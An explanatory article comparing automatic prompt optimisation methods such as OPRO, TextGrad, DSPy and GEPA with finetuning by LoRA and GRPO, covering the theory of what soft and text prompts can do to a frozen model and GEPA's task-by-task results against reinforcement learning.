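# Prompt optimisation versus finetuning for steering language model behaviour

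## Prompts, weights and what it means to optimise them

Prompt optimisation and finetuning are two ways of adapting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to a particular task or behaviour. Prompt optimisation automatically searches for the instructions or examples that make the model score best, without changing the model. Finetuning is further training that changes the numbers inside the model. Developers use both, often for the same purposes, but not everyone can choose between them, because the owners of many leading models sell access through an interface that accepts text and doesn't expose the model's internals.

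### What a language model computes

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce a whole answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end.

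The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, so changing either shifts the probabilities and therefore the behaviour. The text includes the user's question and anything the developer has placed before it. This may include a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before every input, and worked examples, known as demonstrations. The weights are the numbers set by training, and the 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. An agent is a model that acts over several steps, usually with tools. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's rule for choosing its next action as a function of both the model and its context.

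### One objective, two things to vary

Because text and weights feed the same computation, a single formula can cover both methods. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state it for systems that may contain several model calls. In slightly simplified notation:

J(π, θ) = E μ(Φ(x; π, θ), m)

Here π is the prompt or set of prompts, θ the weights, and Φ the system that turns an input x into an output. The letter m stands for whatever the grader needs, such as the right answer or a set of software tests. The metric μ gives the output a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all tasks of the given kind. Prompt optimisation holds θ fixed and looks for the π with the highest average score. Finetuning usually holds π fixed and adjusts θ. The formula also allows changing both.

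Nobody can compute that average exactly, so every method estimates it from rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with its score, which is called the reward when a method learns from it. Each rollout also leaves a trace, the text record of what happened. Agrawal and colleagues separate the text that the model produces, including its reasoning and tool calls, from the text that the grader produces while scoring. If a model writes a program that does not compile, the reward is 0, but the trace includes the compiler's message, which gives the line number and the type of mistake. Much of the dispute over the two methods is about how much that extra text helps.

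Weights are continuous, so finetuning can use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the objective. A prompt can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no sentence a thousandth of the way from "be brief" to "explain your reasoning". Someone who can only send text to a model also has no access to its gradients. A search over prompts therefore has to propose whole candidates and test them.

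### Changing the weights

Supervised finetuning is training by imitation. The developer collects inputs x paired with good answers y, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of those answers, token by token. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

maximise over θ: Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t; θ)

where the sum runs over every token y_t of every answer, given the input and the earlier part of the answer. The metric μ is absent from this expression. Imitation improves the score only as far as the collected answers deserve imitating.

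Full finetuning also produces a new copy of the entire model for each task, which for GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by keeping each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and training an addition to it, so that the model uses W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers; at a rank of 4 (the width of B and the height of A), B and A together hold 98,304. In the GPT-3 experiments, the file for one task shrank to about 35 megabytes, and Hu and colleagues found quality equal to or better than full finetuning on the models they tried. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* reports that for reinforcement learning even small ranks do as well as full finetuning, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's compute at about 67 per cent of full finetuning's. A study that compares prompting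 only with full finetuning therefore overstates the compute and storage that finetuning needs.

Reinforcement learning needs no model answers. The model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. The variant that appears most often in comparisons with prompt optimisation is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of attempts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

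Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a model makes four attempts at an algebra problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The first reward is 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below it. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.43. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first attempt and lowers the probability of those in the other three, by an amount that depends on the advantage. If all four attempts had failed or all four had succeeded, every deviation would be zero and the advantages would provide no training signal.

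GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an attempt. If the first nine steps are sound and the tenth is wrong, all ten count as failure. This is one form of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which step caused the result. The GRPO objective also includes a term that limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and another that penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting one.

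GRPO uses less memory than PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO uses the group's mean instead. This requires more sampling because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, an attempt's advantage depends entirely on its peers. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, with questions drawn from a pool of about 144,000. Its seven-billion-weight model, which had already gone through supervised finetuning, improved from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH set. A trained reward model scored the attempts. In many later set-ups a program checks the answer instead, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same advantage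 formula with rewards of 1 and 0, as in the algebra example.

### Searching for better text

Automatic prompt search began with methods that still needed the inside of the model. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, worked with models that fill in a blank, and classified film reviews by the word the model put there. Their program attached a few extra tokens to every review. It used gradients to estimate which replacement for one of these tokens would most raise the probability of the correct label, tested the most promising replacements, and kept the one under which the correct labels were most probable. With the model RoBERTa, accuracy reached 91.4 per cent, against 85.2 for a handwritten prompt and 96.7 for a finetuned RoBERTa. The winning prompt read "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It is text, but it explains nothing to a human reader. (A related line of work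 gave up words altogether and trained soft prompts, sequences of learned vectors placed before the input.)

Once models could write good instructions, gradients were no longer needed to optimise prompts. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) presented a method called APE. A model is given a handful of inputs with their correct outputs and proposes instructions that might have produced those outputs. APE then tests each instruction with the target model on training examples and scores it by either the share of correct answers or the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It drops weak candidates after a small sample to save model calls. The chosen instructions equalled or beat human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks. Repeatedly generating variations on the best candidates added little, so most of the gain came from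 proposing many instructions and measuring them.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced OPRO in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. At each step, the proposing model receives earlier prompts with their training accuracies, sorted from worst to best, along with a few sample problems, and generates several new prompts. OPRO again selects prompts by training accuracy. Its best-known prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", brought Google's PaLM 2-L to 80.2 per cent on GSM8K. The standard handwritten prompt, "Let's think step by step", scored 71.8, and a wordier prompt with much the same meaning scored 58.8. Such large differences between near-synonyms are a good reason to search by machine, but also a reason for caution, because nothing in the wording explains them and the best prompt for one model need not be the best for another.

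*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProTeGi, a system that improves prompts using written explanations of their errors as well as scores. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on a batch of examples, collects the errors, and has a model describe what in the prompt could have caused them. Further model calls edit the prompt to fix the fault and add paraphrased versions. The system then keeps four prompts for the next round based on their scores on randomly chosen training examples, running few trials on unpromising candidates. On four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules, the method beat the starting prompt by an average of 15.3 per cent and an undirected search in the style of APE by 3.9 per cent.

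Pryzant and colleagues called the written criticism a "gradient", and *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the analogy to chains of model calls. Criticism of the final answer is used to criticise whatever produced that answer, and so on back to the prompt, much as training passes numerical gradients back through the layers of a network. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the weaker GPT-3.5 solved the problems. After twelve revisions, each based on three examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 72.9 to 81.1 per cent. The revised prompt instructed it to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and check each calculation. *TextGrad* acknowledges the analogy's limits by calling it a metaphor. A numerical gradient is calculated from the model itself, whereas a written one is another model's opinion and may be wrong, so *TextGrad* keeps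 a new prompt only if it improves the score on a separate validation set.

Many applications chain several prompts together, for instance one that writes a search query and one that answers from the results. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) treats such a chain as a program whose prompts a compiler fills in. The compiler runs the program on training inputs, keeps the traces whose final output passes the metric, and cuts them into demonstrations for each step, so nobody has to label the intermediate steps by hand. It can then search for the set of demonstrations that scores best. On arithmetic problems, compilation raised the scores of simple GPT-3.5 programs from 33 to 82 per cent. The same successful traces can also be used to finetune a small model.

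At that stage, *DSPy* mainly tuned demonstrations. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimiser that tunes instructions as well. For each step, MIPRO has a model draft several instructions from a summary of the data and the program, and it collects demonstrations as *DSPy* does. It then fits a statistical model to trial runs to estimate which combinations tend to score well on the whole task, and uses those estimates to choose later trials. It tests the best combinations on the full training set before selecting one. MIPRO beat simpler optimisers on five of seven programs, by up to 13 per cent. Demonstrations often produced the largest gains, though instructions mattered more where a task had conditional rules. A later version, MIPROv2, was the leading prompt optimiser that Agrawal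 and colleagues set out to beat with GEPA, in which a model reads traces and rewrites the prompts.

The basic loop is still in use. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) splits a few hundred examples in half. A model revises the prompt in response to failures on one half, and the other half is used to choose among the revisions. This process runs for at most three rounds, and a separate test set is used only at the end. Without that separation, a search that tries enough prompts will find one that suits its own examples by luck.

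### Four grounds of comparison

Prompt optimisation and finetuning can be compared on performance, cost, readability and suitability for multi-step tasks. Performance means the score on tasks that the optimiser has not seen, and how good it looks can depend on the baseline. For example, *AutoPrompt* looks strong compared with a handwritten prompt but weak compared with finetuning.

Prompt optimisation and finetuning differ in how much computation they need up front and at each call. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, while *TextGrad* optimised its GSM8K prompt with 36 training examples, plus a validation run after each revision. But the model has to process a long prompt again at every call, whereas a LoRA adapter adds no delay once it is merged into the weights.

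The usual argument for prompts is readability, since a person can check an instruction but cannot check a weight matrix in the same way. However, optimised prompts are readable only if the search keeps to ordinary language, as the *AutoPrompt* string shows.

Suitability for multi-step tasks is the hardest property to judge from the early experiments, because most of them score a short answer to a single question. An agent that repairs software may make dozens of tool calls and get a pass or fail result from the tests only at the end. Basic GRPO then gives every call the same advantage, and a prompt optimiser has to find the faulty call in a very long trace.

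## How a learned prompt acts on a frozen model

A prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so it can act only through computations that training has already fixed. Soft prompts are easier to analyse than text because their learned vectors vary continuously, and a short equation describes their effect on one part of the model. The equation implies a limit on what prompts can do. Most of the theoretical dispute is about how much of that limit still applies in a full-sized model.

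### Training vectors instead of words

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that its layers then transform. A text prompt can only supply the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary, but the layers accept any vector of the right length. A developer with access to the model's internals can therefore put a few vectors that need not match any token before the input and adjust them by gradient descent, as finetuning adjusts weights.

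*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) learns a prefix of internal vectors for every layer, replacing those the layer would have computed for some preceding text. When GPT-2 was used to turn data tables into sentences, training about 250,000 numbers, equivalent to 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters, gave results comparable to full finetuning. On news summaries with BART, a prefix of the same relative size scored 35.05 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 37.25 for finetuning. Prefixes did better than finetuning on average when examples were scarce. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

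*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, which trains vectors at the input layer only. For the largest T5 model, with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 trainable numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, prompt tuning did worse than full finetuning on small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion weights. The largest model also did well with a single vector, whereas most of the smaller ones needed more.

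These results date from 2021 and come mostly from tasks with short answers. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still lists unstable training, longer inputs and weaker results on small models among the method's problems. Recent work uses soft prompts mainly as detachable modules. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with expert copies of a model, each trained by reinforcement learning in a field such as mathematics or coding. They collect each expert's correct answers and train 256 vectors that make the original model reproduce them. To combine fields, they place the soft prompts one after another. Four of them raised a small model's average on four benchmarks from 50.41 to 67.83, compared with 67.79 for a method that trained a single model on all four experts.

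Soft prompts are also efficient to serve. With 32 simultaneous requests, each needing a different adaptation, they produced output 2.4 times as fast as rank-4 LoRA adapters. Merging the adapters into the weights does not solve this, because all 32 requests share one copy of the model.

### One prefix vector in one attention head

Chatbots run on transformers, networks in which information moves between tokens through a step called attention. Each layer has several attention heads. To process a token, a head compares that token's "query" vector with the "key" vector of each visible token, which gives each visible token a score. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the visible tokens' "value" vectors, and this average is its output. Adding a prefix does not change the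 matrices that produce the queries, keys and values.

Suppose two content tokens have exponentiated scores of 3 and 1. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is t = 0.75v₁ + 0.25v₂. Now add a prefix vector whose exponentiated score is 4. The total rises from 4 to 8, so the prefix takes half the attention and the content weights fall to 0.375 and 0.125. Their ratio is still 3 to 1. If p is the prefix's value vector, the new output is

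t′ = 0.5p + 0.375v₁ + 0.125v₂ = 0.5p + 0.5t

and in general, where a is the share of attention that the prefix takes,

t′ = (1 − a)t + ap

The share a varies from token to token because it depends on how well each token's query matches the prefix's key. The vector p is the same for every input. The prefix can therefore push the head's output in one direction, more strongly for some tokens than for others, but it can't shift the head's attention from the first content token to the second. Finetuning can, because it can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

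Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) set out this derivation in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and confirmed it on the first layer of LLaMA. A longer prefix contributes several value vectors, so the push could in principle change direction with the input. In the prefixes they examined, however, the model divided attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the direction changed little.

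The same limit applies to ordinary prompts, because a word's embedding is one possible soft vector, and the internal vectors that a model computes for a soft prompt are one possible prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the second claim for models in which a token receives information only from earlier tokens, as in most chatbots, provided that the position numbering matches. In these models, the prompt's internal vectors can't depend on the question that follows. The argument doesn't hold for networks such as T5's encoder, where information flows in both directions. It also may not apply to an instruction placed after the user's text, since the model uses that text to compute the instruction's internal vectors.

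### Calling up skills and teaching new ones

Petrov and colleagues infer from the equation that a prefix can elicit skills the model already has but is poorly suited to teaching one that needs a new attention pattern. They tested this on transformers small enough to inspect. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91 per cent accuracy. Full finetuning of that model to sort in descending order reached 85 per cent accuracy, while a one-vector prefix reached 0. The trained head gave most weight to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that pattern.

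Another small model was trained in equal proportion on four tasks, which were sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task applied, so the model divided its probability among them. A one-vector prefix was enough to make this model perform any one of the tasks, with 90 to 98 per cent accuracy. The model already had attention heads for all four, so the prefix only had to push it towards one of the available answers.

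A 40-layer model with the same training learned a new combination, sorting upwards and then adding one, at 93 per cent with a 12-vector prefix. But it reached only 1 per cent on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which none of the four tasks had required. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92 per cent on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0. The size of the prefix therefore doesn't explain the failure. The fixed attention rule doesn't fully explain it either, because this LoRA left the query and key matrices unchanged and altered only the parts of each layer that process tokens separately.

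*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a related boundary without using the attention equation. It treats a trained model as a predictor that infers from the text so far which of its training tasks it is facing, with the prompt as additional evidence. The networks were trained on sequences of flips from coins of every possible bias, and the first target was a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time.

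An ideal predictor that starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and sees one head in six flips gives the next head a probability of (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.25. After no heads in six flips, it gives 0.125. No six-flip prompt produces exactly 0.2, and the predictor keeps updating its estimate after the prompt ends, so an exhaustive search over real six-flip sequences fell short of the best possible score. Six soft vectors reached that score because they can put the network into internal states that no sequence of flips would produce.

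The other target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 20 and 80 per cent. The best strategy is to begin undecided and commit to one coin after a few flips. A prefix can't easily produce this strategy, because more evidence normally concentrates probability on a single bias instead of splitting it between two distant ones. No prefix reached the best score, and lengthening the soft prompt from 6 to 25 vectors didn't help. Full finetuning and LoRA both succeeded on the transformer. Although training had covered both coins, the prompt could only identify one familiar task and could not give the model a new starting distribution over two.

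### What changes in deeper layers

The fixed 3-to-1 ratio applies only where the head's content inputs stay the same, which in practice means the first layer. Everything that layer passes on now contains some of p. In a simplified two-layer model, token i arrives at the second layer as (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ + aᵢp. If H stands for the second layer's query and key matrices combined, the score that token i gives token j, before exponentiation and up to a constant factor, is

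(1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)tᵢᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼtᵢᵀHp + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ)pᵀHtⱼ + aᵢaⱼpᵀHp

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The terms with p can raise or lower the attention that particular content tokens receive, so the ratio between them can now change. But only the first term compares the two tokens' own vectors with each other, and the rule for that comparison, H, can be changed by finetuning but not by the prefix. In a real model, non-linear steps between the attention layers complicate the effect. Petrov and colleagues say it remains open how far their limits apply to large models.

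Measurements on larger models are evidence against the simplest version of the theory. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns in language models considerably and still performed badly, so fixed patterns can't be the main reason for the poor results. It points instead to the share a. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes a large share and displaces information from the input, but a relatively short one takes too small a share to have much effect. This explanation relies only on the mixing equation, and it holds even if the content ratios shift in later layers.

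### Prompts that can compute anything

A separate group of proofs seems to contradict these limits. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired. Each prefix vector stores a location and the output that belongs there. The head compares the input with all the stored locations and averages their outputs, giving most weight to the nearest. The head's specially chosen weights push the attention on the input towards zero, so a is almost 1 and the old output t contributes almost nothing. The ratio between content tokens no longer matters, because the prefix works as a lookup table.

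The table can be enormous. The prefix length that the proof guarantees is sufficient grows as (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere. At m = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies that length by 2³⁷⁸. For a transformer with trainable weights, the number of parameters grows as (1/ε)ᵐ, so halving the error multiplies it by only 2⁸. The prefix figure is an upper bound and may be far larger than necessary, but it gives no reason to expect prompts to be an efficient substitute for training.

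In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for text. They construct one transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program, and the transformer is in effect its interpreter. The program consists of simple instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0 or 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 1. The model writes down each step and uses that record to work out the state of the tape. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens.

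Both proofs start from specially chosen weights and show that suitable prompts exist for them. A developer has to use whatever weights pretraining produced, and the proofs don't show that suitable prompts exist for those. Petrov and colleagues call their construction for general sequences highly unlikely to arise from training on real data. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) has the same restriction, since its eight-layer transformer uses a special activation function in the first layer. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that proving a good prefix exists doesn't show that training can find it.

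The objection about special weights is now weaker for soft prompts. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends the approximation results to networks with random weights. In the coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues also found that six soft vectors brought an untrained transformer close to the ideal predictor for coins of unknown bias, although its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. Neither result applies to text prompts, because such vectors can't be written as text.

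### Limits on text, and a test on larger models

Recent theory on text prompts mostly finds limits. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the best prompt of bounded length is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also show that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers through text prompts of reasonable length. As the prompt grows, attention spreads over more tokens and the outputs for different questions become alike. The proof by Qiu and colleagues avoids this dilution because its idealised attention can put all its weight on one token, however long the text is.

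Yu and colleagues prove that when an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the answer's average probability per token, and they recommend keeping prompt length proportional to answer length. The theorem applies to a fixed answer, but a model in use writes its own. A short instruction that changes the first sentence also changes the text the model continues from, which is how the "Take a deep breath" prompt can affect a long solution.

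Their bound on generalisation is also far from practice. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound requires nearly 900,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that success rates on the examples and on new cases differ by at most ten percentage points. *TextGrad* used only a few dozen, plus a validation set. The bound requires so many because the theorem covers every transformer and every prompt of that length, including prompts that no sensible search would produce.

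*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate facts a transformer can memorise from a prompt, including a soft prompt, grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that the total new information has a ceiling however long the prompt becomes. A task that depends on a large body of new facts is therefore a poor candidate for prompting alone. For tasks that depend on existing skills, *Skill Neologisms* (2026) informally states the usual condition that the new task must not be too different from those in pretraining. It is hard to predict which tasks fail to meet this condition when models are trained on much of the written record.

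Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a soft prompt of 256 vectors can recover most of what reinforcement learning adds to a model. They tested 23 combinations of model and task in mathematics, coding and agent work. The frozen model with a soft prompt recovered at least 90 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning in 22 of them, and matched or beat the expert, the model trained with reinforcement learning, in 15. These figures are somewhat generous because they use the best prompt evaluated in each setting, and in one agent setting the prompted model also received the expert's predictions of where the bugs were. The vectors were learned from the expert's correct answers, so the expert's weights had to be trained first.

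Written instructions did much worse than soft prompts in the same study. For one mathematics expert, the soft prompt reduced the KL divergence between the original model and the expert by 86.8 per cent, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions with the same intent reduced it by at most 2.1 per cent. But a model could remain far from the expert by this measure and still get many of the same answers right.

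## Prompt evolution against reinforcement learning on six tasks

A prompt can raise a model's score without reproducing what reinforcement learning does inside the model. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues released in July 2025 and revised in February 2026, is the best-known attempt to show that prompts can raise scores more than reinforcement learning does. In the revised figures, GEPA's prompts beat weights trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by about six percentage points on average over six tasks, with far fewer rollouts. How far this result applies to prompts and weights in general depends on the details of GEPA's search and the GRPO runs.

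### One round of the search

One of the six tasks is HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches with the question, summarises what it found, writes a new search query, searches and summarises again, and then answers. Each step that calls the model is a module with its own prompt. A "candidate" in GEPA is a complete set of these prompts, and optimisation starts from a single candidate whose prompts are very short.

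The developer supplies a training set of problems and a validation set for ranking candidates. GEPA also needs a feedback function, which returns a score and text describing how the attempt went. For HotpotQA, this text lists the relevant articles the system has not yet retrieved at each stage.

In each round, GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and one of its modules, cycling through the modules in turn. It runs the candidate on three training problems and records the traces. In a step called reflection, a language model then receives the module's current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and rewrites only that prompt. The model is told to include any strategy that seems to generalise, as well as niche facts about the task, because the system may not have access to those facts later.

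GEPA then runs the revised system on the same three problems. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the revision to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set; otherwise, it discards the revision. When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest validation average.

A rejected revision therefore uses six rollouts, three before the rewrite and three after. An accepted revision uses 306 on HotpotQA, because it is also run on the 300 validation problems. The HotpotQA run with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, called the reflecting model 64 times. At six rollouts per call, that accounts for 384 of the run's 6,871 rollouts. Nearly all the rest were used to evaluate candidates.

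GEPA also uses reflection for credit assignment. If the new search query just repeats the question, the trace contains that query and the feedback lists the article it failed to find, so the reflecting model can identify which prompt caused the failure. GRPO uses only the final score. GEPA's loop works the same way whether or not a higher score is desirable, and Agrawal and colleagues also used it to find prompts that make a model fail.

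### Choosing which prompt to revise

The obvious policy is to revise the best candidate found so far, but it tends to get stuck. In one run with this policy, the search found a single improvement and then spent its remaining budget on failed attempts to improve it again. GEPA instead compares candidates problem by problem. Suppose three prompts have these scores on three validation problems:

| Prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average |
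|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The best score on every problem is 1. A and C reach it on problem 1, only A on problem 2 and only B on problem 3. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every problem and better on problem 2. A and B form the Pareto front. GEPA picks one of them with probability proportional to the number of problems on which it has the best score, so A has a two-thirds chance and B a one-third chance. B's average is no higher than C's, but B solves a problem that A fails, and the wording that made the difference may be worth developing.

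*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reconstructs a GEPA run on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with a DeepSeek model. Two revisions failed on their small batch, so GEPA never ran them on the full validation set. A later revision did better than the leading prompt on some problems but not on average, so GEPA kept it on the front as a possible parent without making it the leader. The winning prompt raised accuracy on unseen problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. A hand-written prompt gained 2 points, which could have been chance.

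Agrawal and colleagues tested how much GEPA's Pareto selection rule contributes by replacing it and keeping the rest of the loop unchanged. On the four tasks whose systems have several prompts, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.84 before optimisation. Always revising the best candidate raised this to 54.89. Keeping the four best candidates, much as ProTeGi does, gave 53.95, and the Pareto rule gave 61.28. Reading traces and rewriting prompts thus produced about half of GEPA's gain on these tasks without the Pareto rule.

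The rule may matter less when a better model writes the revisions. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) repeatedly revised a single prompt using feedback from rollouts, without keeping a pool of candidates or a Pareto front. Their method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger revising models. In the GEPA experiments on Qwen3-8B, the model revised its own prompts, so a wide search may partly make up for a weak reviser.

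GEPA also has an optional step called Merge, which combines the improved prompts from two candidates that share an ancestor but have improvements in different modules. Merge raised the six-task average for GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, from 65.22 to 66.36. With Qwen3-8B it lowered the average from 54.85 to 52.40, mainly because of a ten-point drop on one task.

### What the search writes

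The prompts that come out of this process are much longer than the ones that go in. For the module that writes the new search query in HotpotQA, the starting prompt and one line of the version evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini read:

| Starting prompt | From the evolved prompt |
|---|---|
| "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." | "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1." |

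Here summary_1 summarises the results of the system's first search. According to the evolved prompt, this search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and the missing articles tend to be about something broader or related. In one of the prompt's examples, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should be for the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". That detail probably comes from a training question, since the reflecting model's instructions encourage keeping such facts.

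A person can read, check and edit this advice, unlike the word string that AutoPrompt produced. A competent developer might have written the same advice on the first day. The starting prompt leaves out both the earlier search and the purpose of the new query, so some of GEPA's gain must come from supplying that missing description.

The revisions on PUPA, a privacy task, fit this reading. The system has to rewrite a user's request so that a more powerful outside model can help without receiving private details. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the starting prompt scored 82.26 on the validation set, and three of the later prompts leading to the winner scored 90.99, 94.44 and 94.67. The largest gain came with general instructions to replace names, dates and places with neutral descriptions. Later versions added narrower cases, such as course codes and client names.

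### The results, task by task

Four of the tasks, HotpotQA, PUPA, HoVer and IFBench, use several prompts. In HoVer, the system must find every Wikipedia article needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether the system follows precise constraints, such as using a word at least three times. Its test constraints do not appear in the training data. The two mathematics tasks, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, use a single prompt that has the model reason before it answers.

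For GRPO, Agrawal and colleagues used four training problems per step and twelve attempts at each problem. Over 500 steps this comes to 24,000 rollouts. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16, tried several settings by hand, including the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty, and checked validation scores every 20 steps to decide when to stop. GEPA's budget varied by task because they matched it to that of MIPROv2, the older prompt optimiser. These are the test scores with Qwen3-8B:

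| Task | Untrained | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
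| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA leads GRPO by about 10 points on the four tasks with several prompts, but GRPO leads by 2.7 points on the two mathematics tasks, a difference that the six-task average does not show.

Most of GEPA's overall lead comes from the retrieval tasks. It correctly answered 57 more of the 300 test questions than GRPO on HotpotQA, and succeeded on 41 more of 300 on HoVer. Gaps of that size are unlikely to be luck. The other differences are smaller, and the scores come without error ranges. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question out of about 123, which is effectively a tie. Neither method changed much on IFBench, where GRPO fell below the untrained model by the equivalent of three test items out of 294 and GEPA rose above it by five.

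GRPO's win on AIME-2025 needs the same caution. The test has 30 problems, and the model attempted each five times. GRPO got 57 of the 150 attempts right (38%), GEPA 48 (32%) and the untrained model 41 (27.33%). The starting level is also uncertain. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) re-ran the untrained Qwen3-8B and reported 47.33%, which is higher than GRPO's score after training. The two measurements of the untrained model differ by 20 points, more than any effect of optimisation on this task.

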